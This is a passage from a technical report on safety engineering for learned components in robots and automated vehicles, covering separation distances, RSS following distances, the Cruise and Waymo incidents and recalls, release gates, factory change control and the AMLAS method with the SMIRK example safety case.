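| Person's movement at 1.6 m/s | 0.166 m | 1.60 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.020 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.050 m | 0.35 m |
| Reach before detection | not included | 0.20 m |
| Position errors | under 0.001 m (robot only) | 0.10 m |
| Total | 0.236 m | 2.55 m |

The UR10e figure is too low for an arm at full speed. An arm that slows evenly from 5 metres per second to a standstill in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres, not 50, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres. The example also assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, which covers the robot's control loop but leaves no time for a network to process an image. In the camera cell, each extra 0.1 seconds of processing adds 26 centimetres.

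Designers can also make the safety distance too short by measuring it from the wrong place. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a distance of about 800 millimetres but measures it from the robot's base. If the arm extends 500 millimetres towards the operator, only about 300 millimetres remain between them.

Instead of stopping at one fixed distance, a robot can slow down gradually. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives the highest permitted speed from the current distance. If the arm brakes at a constant rate a, and C now includes the position errors, solving the distance formula for the robot's speed gives

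v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(S − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

The arm in the camera cell brakes at about 1.43 metres per second squared. It may move at 1 metre per second when the person is 2.55 metres away and at 0.46 metres per second when the person is 1.5 metres away. It must stand still when the person is 0.78 metres away.

The result depends on the accuracy of the distance the camera supplies. If the network places someone 1 metre too far away, the arm will move at 0.98 metres per second when it should move at 0.46. The calculation also assumes that people move at the standard walking speed. Someone who runs at 3 metres per second covers 3 metres during the one-second response, which raises the required distance to almost 4 metres.

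Power and force limiting avoids this dependence on perception. It allows contact but limits the robot's speed so that a collision transfers too little energy to injure the part of the body it hits. The limit can stay in force all the time, so it still works when the camera fails to detect someone. The drawback is that the robot must move slowly.

### When stopping is dangerous

Both methods protect people only if a stationary robot is harmless. A robot holding a heavy part with a vacuum or magnetic gripper may drop it when the power goes off, so the gripper needs its own stored energy or a mechanical lock. A load on a cable keeps moving after the crane stops. If a crane moving at 1 metre per second stops abruptly, a load on a 4-metre cable swings about 64 centimetres further (1 × √(4/9.81)). The separation distance has to include that swing, or the crane has to brake gently enough to prevent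 it.

Cutting the power is the standard response for a fixed arm, but it would create a new hazard with a humanoid robot, which needs power to stay balanced. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone about that far away as it falls, or further away if its arm is outstretched. The robot could instead stop walking but keep balancing, or kneel before switching off. Kneeling takes time, though, and someone could walk into range before the robot is down, since a person can walk 3.2 metres in two seconds. Both options make the balance controller part of the safety function, so if that controller is a learned component, the robot no longer has a simple fallback.

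Existing standards don't cover robots that balance actively. BSI, the UK's standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them and that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility. ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft at the start of consultation, so its requirements may change. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into workplaces.

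The draft does not cover places open to the public or hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal. A factory that buys a humanoid robot now has to base the robot's stopping behaviour on the factory's own risk assessment, and should ask the supplier to demonstrate what happens when the robot loses power mid-step while carrying a load.

### Following distance on the road

A car can use the same kind of guard to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules. One rule gives the distance at which the rear car can still stop in time if the front car brakes as hard as possible. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) writes it as

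d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_f. A negative result means any gap is safe. The first three terms are the same as in the tug's switching condition, and the last one allows for the distance the front car covers while it stops.

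Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the rear car reacts in 0.5 seconds and might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the cars brake at 5 (rear) and 8 (front). The safe distance is

10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 metres

If the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the third term rises to 73.5 metres and the required distance rises to about 59 metres. A guard that still keeps 29 metres would, in the worst case, let the car hit a stationary vehicle at about 48 km/h, even though the guard's software works as designed.

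On a wet road, the front car probably brakes less hard too. If its braking falls by the same proportion, to 4.8 m/s², the required distance is 42 metres. But the front car may have better tyres or be on a drier patch, so 42 metres may be too short. The guard needs a cautious estimate of how hard its own car can brake, based for example on road temperature, wiper use and recent wheel slip.

If a car keeps 59 metres from the vehicle ahead on a dry road, other drivers will move into the gap. Each time, the distance becomes unsafe and the car has to brake. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that the prescribed responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel consumption. They also make false alarms more dangerous, since each one could cause hard braking in front of a lorry.

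### Guards that use the same perception

The formula also depends on an accurate measurement of the gap. A guard that takes its data from the learned component can catch a bad plan, but it can't tell when the data is wrong. If the perception software reports 35 metres when the true gap is 25, the guard detects no problem. If the software misses the vehicle altogether, the guard has no distance to check.

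A separate radar that feeds the guard directly would help, provided the radar and the camera don't fail in the same conditions. The guard can then be crude, because it only has to detect that something solid is 25 metres ahead, not identify it as a lorry or a skip.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that an automated car doesn't cause a collision, which is a narrower goal than avoiding every collision. Under RSS, the car isn't responsible if another driver cuts in recklessly. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but a safety case must also cover what the car does after someone else's mistake.

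### Cruise: a car that moved when it should have stayed

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using reports that Cruise had commissioned. Times are in seconds from the robotaxi's first contact with her.

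| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; immediate braking would have avoided contact |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows down |
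| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 6 metres |

The pull-over was a fallback, meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software pulled over because it mistook the impact for a side collision; for other collisions, it would have stayed where it was. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, so the fallback acted on the error it was meant to contain. The car stopped early because it detected a spinning wheel, a signal that didn't depend on recognising a person. Without that signal, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

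The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so this was a performance insufficiency. Koopman points out that the term "minimal risk condition" overstates the safety it provides, because its definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has established where all vulnerable people are, including anyone underneath it, and that waiting briefly for remote staff is justified.

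The timeline supports his view, since remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear the impact on a slightly delayed feed. Waiting even ten seconds might have kept the car from dragging the pedestrian. Cruise recalled 950 systems and changed the software so that a car in this situation would stay still.

Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. But a rule never to move after a collision would also be wrong on a level crossing or next to a burning vehicle. A reasonable default is for the car to stay put after contact with anything it can't identify, unless it is in one of a short list of dangerous places where it may request permission to move.

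### Waymo: cars that waited when they should have moved

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

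In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) disclosed that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though some had other causes, such as congestion. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), counted stops as vehicles and described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice the number operating in the area.

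*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effect on the city. The agency identified 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency counts at least four vehicles that first responders had to move, while Waymo knows of two.

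The backlog doesn't explain every problem. Firefighters found a Waymo in their way at about 2:20 p.m., at the burning substation that caused the outage, but Waymo says requests didn't start to rise well above normal until about 5 p.m. Faster answers about traffic lights might not have helped that car, because it needed information about the emergency scene.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the cause was partly a design choice, because Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was small. Waiting is cautious for a single uncertain car but creates a hazard when hundreds of cars do it at once.

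Staffing based on average demand fails when one event affects many cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). The request rates below are invented for illustration. If each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, only 25 agents are busy on average. Now suppose a blackout affects 800 cars, and each asks again after every three minutes of driving. The other 2,200 cars occupy 18 agents, and the remaining 52 can answer about 104 requests a minute. Each of the 800 cars then gets an answer only every 7.7 minutes and spends more than four of those minutes waiting.

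Smith, a legal scholar, adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays worse, and that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival wouldn't clear such a jam if the car at the front had sent its request last. Smith has long wanted the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard that would rule out a pause in a live traffic lane. SAE found a similar gap in the UN regulation.

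Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a company manager told a hearing that cars in a marked region no longer have to request confirmation at dark signals. This removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a check on the cars' decisions to cross. Even if all 7,000 crossings were independent, uneventful and unconfirmed, they would support an upper limit of only about one dangerous crossing in 2,300. Waymo hasn't said how many of them an agent had confirmed, so the evidence for crossing without confirmation is weaker than that.

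### What remote assistance can and cannot provide

Remote assistants usually advise the vehicle rather than drive it. Waymo's agents don't steer, and only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). An agent can tell a waiting car whether a police officer is waving it through, confirm that it should stay put, or call an ambulance. Calling an ambulance needs a written procedure. In the Cruise case, Koopman found no sign that the remote staff contacted the emergency services, and a bystander made the call.

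Remote agents can't prevent a collision that is seconds away, because they need time to understand the situation. Senator Markey's office questioned seven US self-driving companies and found that they set different limits for the delay between car and agent. All seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office notes that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. If a car can follow bad advice, the agent is another source of error, and the car's own safety checks must cover the agent's instructions too.

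The connection can also fail in the same event that makes help necessary. The San Francisco outage disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports, and an earthquake could do so for much longer. A fallback that needs an agent's answer is therefore incomplete. The requirement should state how long a car may wait, what it does if nobody replies, and where it may stop. For example:

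If no agent has replied within 30 seconds, the car must move to a stopping place where it doesn't block junctions, tram tracks or fire-station exits. It must be able to do this without a network connection.

Testers can disconnect a car on a test track to check whether it reaches a safe place on its own, and can simulate a whole fleet to find the longest wait during a blackout. If the car can't find a safe way there, it has to stay where it is, so the operator also needs enough people and tow trucks nearby. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required operators to let first responders reach a human by phone within 30 seconds, but the operator may still have to send someone to move the car.

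Factories can also have too few people to respond when many machines stop at once. A brief voltage dip may stop 40 robot cells with only one technician on shift to restart them. The technician needs to check that nobody is inside each cell, but may be tempted to skip this under pressure to resume production. The restart procedure should therefore prevent each cell from restarting until someone has checked it, however many cells are waiting.

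## Monitoring after release and controlling updates

A fallback limits the harm from one error, but every car or machine with the same software may repeat the error until someone corrects its cause. The work after release follows a cycle:

1. Collect events, including near misses, with the software version, place, conditions and any remote assistance.
2. Find the cause that a group of events shares.
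3. Restrict operation so that the machines avoid the dangerous situation in the meantime.
4. Correct the software, the data or the procedure.
5. Validate the correction and check what else it changed.
6. Release it in stages.
7. Check in service that the events have stopped.

Three Waymo recalls provide an unusually detailed public record of this cycle. In a US recall, the manufacturer files a report with NHTSA that describes the defect, its chronology and the remedy. Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates them itself, so it may file long after correcting the defect. For example, Waymo submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) in May 2025 for software that predates a release of 7 November 2024.

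| | School buses (25E084) | Flood water (26E026) | Construction zones (26E035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Period covered | 20 August to 5 November 2025 | March 2022 to April 2026 | March 2022 to May 2026 |
| First event in the filing | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Restriction on driving | None listed | The same day | After the Phoenix events, and again on 19 May |
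| Software correction in all cars | 17 November 2025 | None in the filing | 29 June 2026 |
| Main problem | Inconsistency between versions | Inadequate response | Failure of recognition, sometimes wrong priorities |

### School buses: a new version changed an old behaviour

Waymo's software includes a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, the feature could for the first time make a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, because the software classified the car as blocking the bus.

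Testing the prediction software alone might miss inconsistency between versions, because the predictions could improve on average while the planning software uses some of them badly. The whole system has to repeat old scenarios after a change to any part.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its field monitoring recorded the first event that it later traced to the change. Engineers found the cause in October, after passings had become more frequent, and on 30 October the company decided to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule. It updated the cars in steps between 5 and 17 November, decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, and filed the report on 10 December. Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour.

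The diagnosis was fairly quick, but eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last update. The filing lists no restriction on driving near school buses in that time. On 20 November, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours. A district spokesperson told CBS News that the company refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The head of NHTSA's defects office, Tanya Topka, also asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to.

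The changed prediction probably wasn't the only cause. Waymo attributes 12 citations to it, all from 25 September or later. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports that the city's schools had counted six passings since May, three months before the release.

### Checking whether the school-bus correction worked

According to the Austin school district (Austin ISD), Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times by 20 November, an average of 1.5 times a week. Five of these came after Waymo assured the district in a 5 November letter that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because some cars had not yet received them.

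Later violations are harder to explain. CBS News reports one on 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. A sixth followed on 14 January. These six occurred over about five school weeks, allowing for holidays. At the earlier rate, seven or eight would be expected in that time, and six or fewer would occur by chance about 38% of the time. The Austin figures therefore showed no clear improvement by mid-January, although Waymo claimed a "material improvement" in a statement to The Independent (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*).

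Waymo and the school district had meanwhile tried a joint exercise. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour session in a car park in early December with two Waymo cars and seven buses. Such a session is useful for recording different patterns of warning lights, but it can't show that a rare failure has been fixed. Even 200 approaches without an error would only support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 67.

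One of the January violations had a cause outside the car's software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate manufacturers, reconstructed the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

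A correction to the yielding feature could not have prevented this incident. To remove the hazard, Waymo would also have to change what the remote assistant sees, how the question is worded, or whether the assistant's answer can override a stop arm that the car has detected. Validation should therefore include the remote staff and their screens. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents.

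### The recall query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the reason given in NHTSA's opening document, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

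NHTSA's total count of Waymo school bus incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that goes through the opening document. The total is probably larger than the public counts. Austin and Atlanta had reported at least 20 passings before the remedy date and, by the end of January, no more than 14 after it. NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after that date, so if it counted all of the early ones, it must know of more than 20 later ones.

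Although a majority of the incidents came after the remedy date, the correction may still have reduced their rate, because the period afterwards was much longer. The remedy date came about nine weeks after the wide release and about 51 weeks before the query. At a constant weekly rate, 85% of the incidents would have come after the remedy date. If the share were 60%, the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three quarters. But a remedy is supposed to remove the defect, so NHTSA has good reason to ask about the incidents that still occurred.

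The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". If the claim is complete, it is fairly strong evidence of a later improvement. At the 2025 rate, Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. However, a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, as the first event in Waymo's chronology shows. Waymo also wants further talks about how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

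KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief as claiming in December 2025 that the update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin police countered that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester received no second citation. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. A fair comparison would use the number of passings per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo and human drivers.

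In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks Waymo for its share of these data, including how often each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus. The letter is a good model for an operator's own records. For each incident, NHTSA requests the exact software and hardware version and when the car requested remote help. For each relevant change since March 2020, it requests the date, the reason, the versions before and after, and whether the old version was taken out of service. Waymo also had to list changes planned for the next 120 days.

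In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. She ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before hitting her, whereas an attentive human driver, according to Waymo's model, would have hit her at about 23 km/h. This comparison starts from the car's actual speed, so it does not show whether the car should have approached more slowly. NHTSA is also examining how the car should behave near schools at drop-off time.

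### Flood water: detection without an adequate response

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. More training images of floods might not have helped, since the car had already detected the water but lacked a rule or learned behaviour that made it stop.

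Waymo restricted operation the same day, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, and decided on 24 April to issue a recall. It acted much faster than in the school-bus case, but the restriction was also easier to make, because rain affects some roads on some days, whereas school buses run every school day. The protection depends on Waymo predicting where water will collect, so a car can still meet a flood from a burst main on a dry day.

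In a letter of 11 May 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA classed the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. The restriction appears to have remained the main protection for more than six months. A November 2026 news summary, Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, still describes the technical correction as unfinished.

### Construction zones: correcting one route into a hazard

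The third recall involved two groups of events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that on 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The Phoenix events are therefore failures of recognition, while some of the Bay Area cars may have recognised the cones and made the wrong decision. The April measures dealt mainly with closures announced in advance, which may be why they didn't prevent the May events.

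Waymo stopped motorway driving again on 19 May and began updating the software on 16 June. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo began to resume motorway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. A sound release rule would allow each car back on motorways only after it had the update.

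The problem came back in the autumn. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's motorways in November 2026 after cars had entered active construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped motorway driving throughout the US. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for closed motorway lanes, without a final remedy. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, gives the scope as 4,488 vehicles and counts 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November.

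NHTSA had already investigated Waymo cars entering construction zones. It opened that investigation in May 2024 and closed it in July 2025 because of Waymo's recalls, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). The final check after a correction should therefore count every entry into a closed lane, whatever the cause. Counting only repeats of the diagnosed failure would have made the June update look more successful than it was.

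A second recall filed the same day concerned consistency over time. A Waymo car stopped as instructed at a junction where police were directing traffic, then lost sight of the officer, moved off and collided with another vehicle. The car should have treated the instruction as still valid after the officer disappeared from view.

### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which the driver must supervise, after four crashes in visibility reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency planned to examine whether the system detects such conditions and responds properly, and whether Tesla's updates had changed its performance in them.

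Driver supervision makes the effect of an update harder to measure. A driver who brakes in time prevents a crash, so a fall in crashes may reflect more attentive drivers, clearer weather or better software. To tell these apart, Tesla would have to count how often the system was active in poor visibility, how often it gave a warning, and how often drivers intervened without a warning.

### Why staged release cannot replace validation

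In a staged release, a company first installs the new version on a small part of its fleet, then installs it more widely if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many cars have a serious new defect, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week. With the update in 10% of the cars, it would take ten weeks to collect the 3,000 failure-free encounters that support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Updating the whole fleet at once would shorten this to one week but expose every car to any new defect.

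Engineers can gather evidence sooner by running the new version in the background, where it receives the live sensor data but doesn't control the car. This works well for checking whether a stationary car would start to move too early. It works less well for anything that happens after the two versions would have acted differently, because the sensor data then reflects the actions of the version in control. Replayed recordings are a poor test of driving decisions for the same reason.

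The correction should also be as small as possible. Waymo's November 2025 update combined the school-bus correction with other changes to behaviour around buses. Combining them may have been sensible for safety, but it makes the effect of each change harder to determine.

### A release gate with numbers

A release gate is a set of conditions that an update must meet before it reaches the next stage. The figures below are illustrative. The camera example assumes 100 robot cells, each with ten entries an hour; a permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000; and a pressure mat that independently stops the arm and records entries.

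| | Robotaxi near stopped school buses | Person-detection camera |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | 59 varied repeats of each recorded passing, no failure | 59 varied repeats of each recorded miss, no miss |
| Lost capabilities overall | 3,000 varied cases that the old version handled, no new failure | 3,000 varied entries that the old version detected, no new miss |
| Lost capabilities by condition | 300 cases each at dusk, in rain and from side streets, no new failure | 300 entries each in low sun, in steam and with kneeling workers, no new miss |
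| First stage | 1% of cars for two weeks | One cell for two weeks |
| Second stage | 10% of cars for four weeks | Ten cells for 10,000 entries |
| Stop the release at once | One confirmed passing | The arm moves while someone is within its reach |
| Roll back | 16 warning events where the old version would produce 10 | 4 misses in 10,000 entries |

If an updated system passes all 3,000 varied test cases, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that it has lost the ability to handle at most about 0.1% of such cases. Passing all 300 cases in one condition gives an upper limit of 1% for that condition.

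Robotaxis pass stopped school buses too rarely for these incidents to guide a small first stage, so the rollback rule counts warning events instead. A warning event could be a car starting to move while the bus's stop arm is out and then stopping again. The rule triggers a rollback at 16 events. If the new version is no worse than the old one, it will reach that number by chance about 5% of the time. If it produces twice as many events as the old one, it will trigger a rollback about 84% of the time.

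The camera's rule similarly triggers a rollback at four misses in 10,000 entries. A camera exactly at its permitted miss rate has about a 2% chance of reaching that limit, while one with five times that rate has about a 73% chance. Rolling back after a single miss would reject an acceptable camera in most trials.

Rolling back helps only if the old version is safer. In the school-bus case, returning to the release before August might have removed the changed prediction, although earlier software also seems to have passed buses, based on the Atlanta count. In the flood and construction cases, the recalls covered software back to 2022, so Waymo had no sound version to return to and could only restrict operation. The gate should therefore specify an operating restriction as well as an old version, and testers should check that the old version still works with current maps and hardware.

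### Change control in a factory

Change control means proposing, testing, approving and recording each change before it goes into production. For a learned component, the record should cover the model file, training data, thresholds, camera position and lighting. For example, if a technician raises a person detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 to reduce false stops, the system will no longer detect a kneeling worker whose detection score is 0.55, even though nobody has retrained the network.

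The person who wants a change shouldn't be the only one who approves it, since false stops cost the production manager money, while failures to detect people may not show up for years. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, and the log must remain available for five years after each upload.

A factory can test an update more safely than a robotaxi company, because it can try the new version on one cell at the weekend. Rolling back may be harder, though. If engineers retrained a robot arm's policy for a new valve, the old version may not recognise that valve, so after a rollback the line would have to return to the old product or stop.

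### When retraining is a substantial modification

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine after sale, whether physical or digital, is a substantial modification only if all of the following apply:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for its stability or mechanical strength.

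Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. A factory that retrains its own models therefore needs to decide, before each change, whether the change would give it these duties.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains a person detector within limits planned in the original assessment | Not substantial, because the manufacturer planned it |
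| The factory retrains an arm policy for a similar part, at the same speed and behind the same fence | Not substantial, because the hazards stay the same |
| The factory retrains the arm to hand parts to workers, and has to add a scanner and change the safety controller | Substantial |
| The factory retrains a person detector, which then misses more kneeling workers | Unclear, because the law asks what protection the machine now needs |

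The last case exposes a weakness in the definition. The retraining has increased the risk, but if the factory can remove that risk by reinstalling the old model, the machine needs no new protective device. On a literal reading, the change might then not be substantial, even though it has made a safety function worse. Worker-protection law would still require the employer to keep the machine safe. If the manufacturer hasn't planned the retraining of a safety function, a prudent factory would treat it as substantial and ask the manufacturer to assess it.

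### Why factory incident data are so thin

A US employer must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an in-patient hospitalisation within 24 hours. The employer doesn't have to report near misses, or state the software version and operating hours of any robot involved. An analyst therefore can't calculate a failure rate or compare two software versions from these reports, although one can at least attempt this for Waymo's school-bus passings.

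Privately run registers fill little of this gap. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* is an entry in a public register of incidents with commercial robots. The entry treats the whole school-bus query as one case, gives the day the query opened as the date of the incident, and cites only press reports. Such a register can help an engineer find hazards to test for, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how often those hazards occur.

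Well-known deaths involving robots also provide little evidence about learned components. In 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany crushed a contractor helping to set it up. Press accounts described a conventionally programmed machine, and the company suspected human error. In South Korea in 2023, a robot that handled boxes of vegetables crushed a man inspecting it, reportedly because it failed to distinguish him from a box. That looks like a perception error, but the press accounts didn't establish whether the robot's sensing used a learned model or something simpler, such as a presence sensor.

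Companies that operate learned components can collect better data by pooling their reports through the supplier. If the owners of 100 similar robot cells report every miss, false stop and manual override, along with operating hours and software version, the supplier can notice a pattern in a few days that might take a year to appear in one cell. A purchase contract can require these reports and require the supplier to warn all other owners when one reports a dangerous miss.

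## Judging whether the safety case is good enough

The safety case, which the UN rules require for automated vehicles, brings together test results, monitoring plans and field records for an approver. Approvers rarely have time to repeat the manufacturer's tests, so they mostly check whether the evidence supports its claims.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the camera system stops the robot before anyone can reach it". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record from operation. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, suppose the system detected all 30,000 entries into the robot's area in a windowless hall. This result supports a claim about a hall with a loading door only if daylight makes no difference, so the argument must include a justification for that assumption. Engineers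 often draw the structure as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building such a case for a learned component. It has six stages, each of which ends with its own argument:

1. Define what the component does in the larger system and which safety requirements fall to it.
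2. Turn those into requirements for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on the training.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

The method is meant for models that learn before release from examples with known answers, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out. It therefore suits a person detector better than Yokogawa's plant controller, which learned by trial and error.

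### SMIRK, a complete published example

Companies seldom publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They built SMIRK to try out AMLAS and warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

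In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something harmless, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about sudden ghost braking.

They derived numerical requirements from these hazards. A separate team then tested the network on 208,884 simulated images. The table gives the results for the network alone and with the check for unfamiliar images. The first three rows are shares of images.

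| Requirement | Limit used in the results | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian correctly found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detection within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
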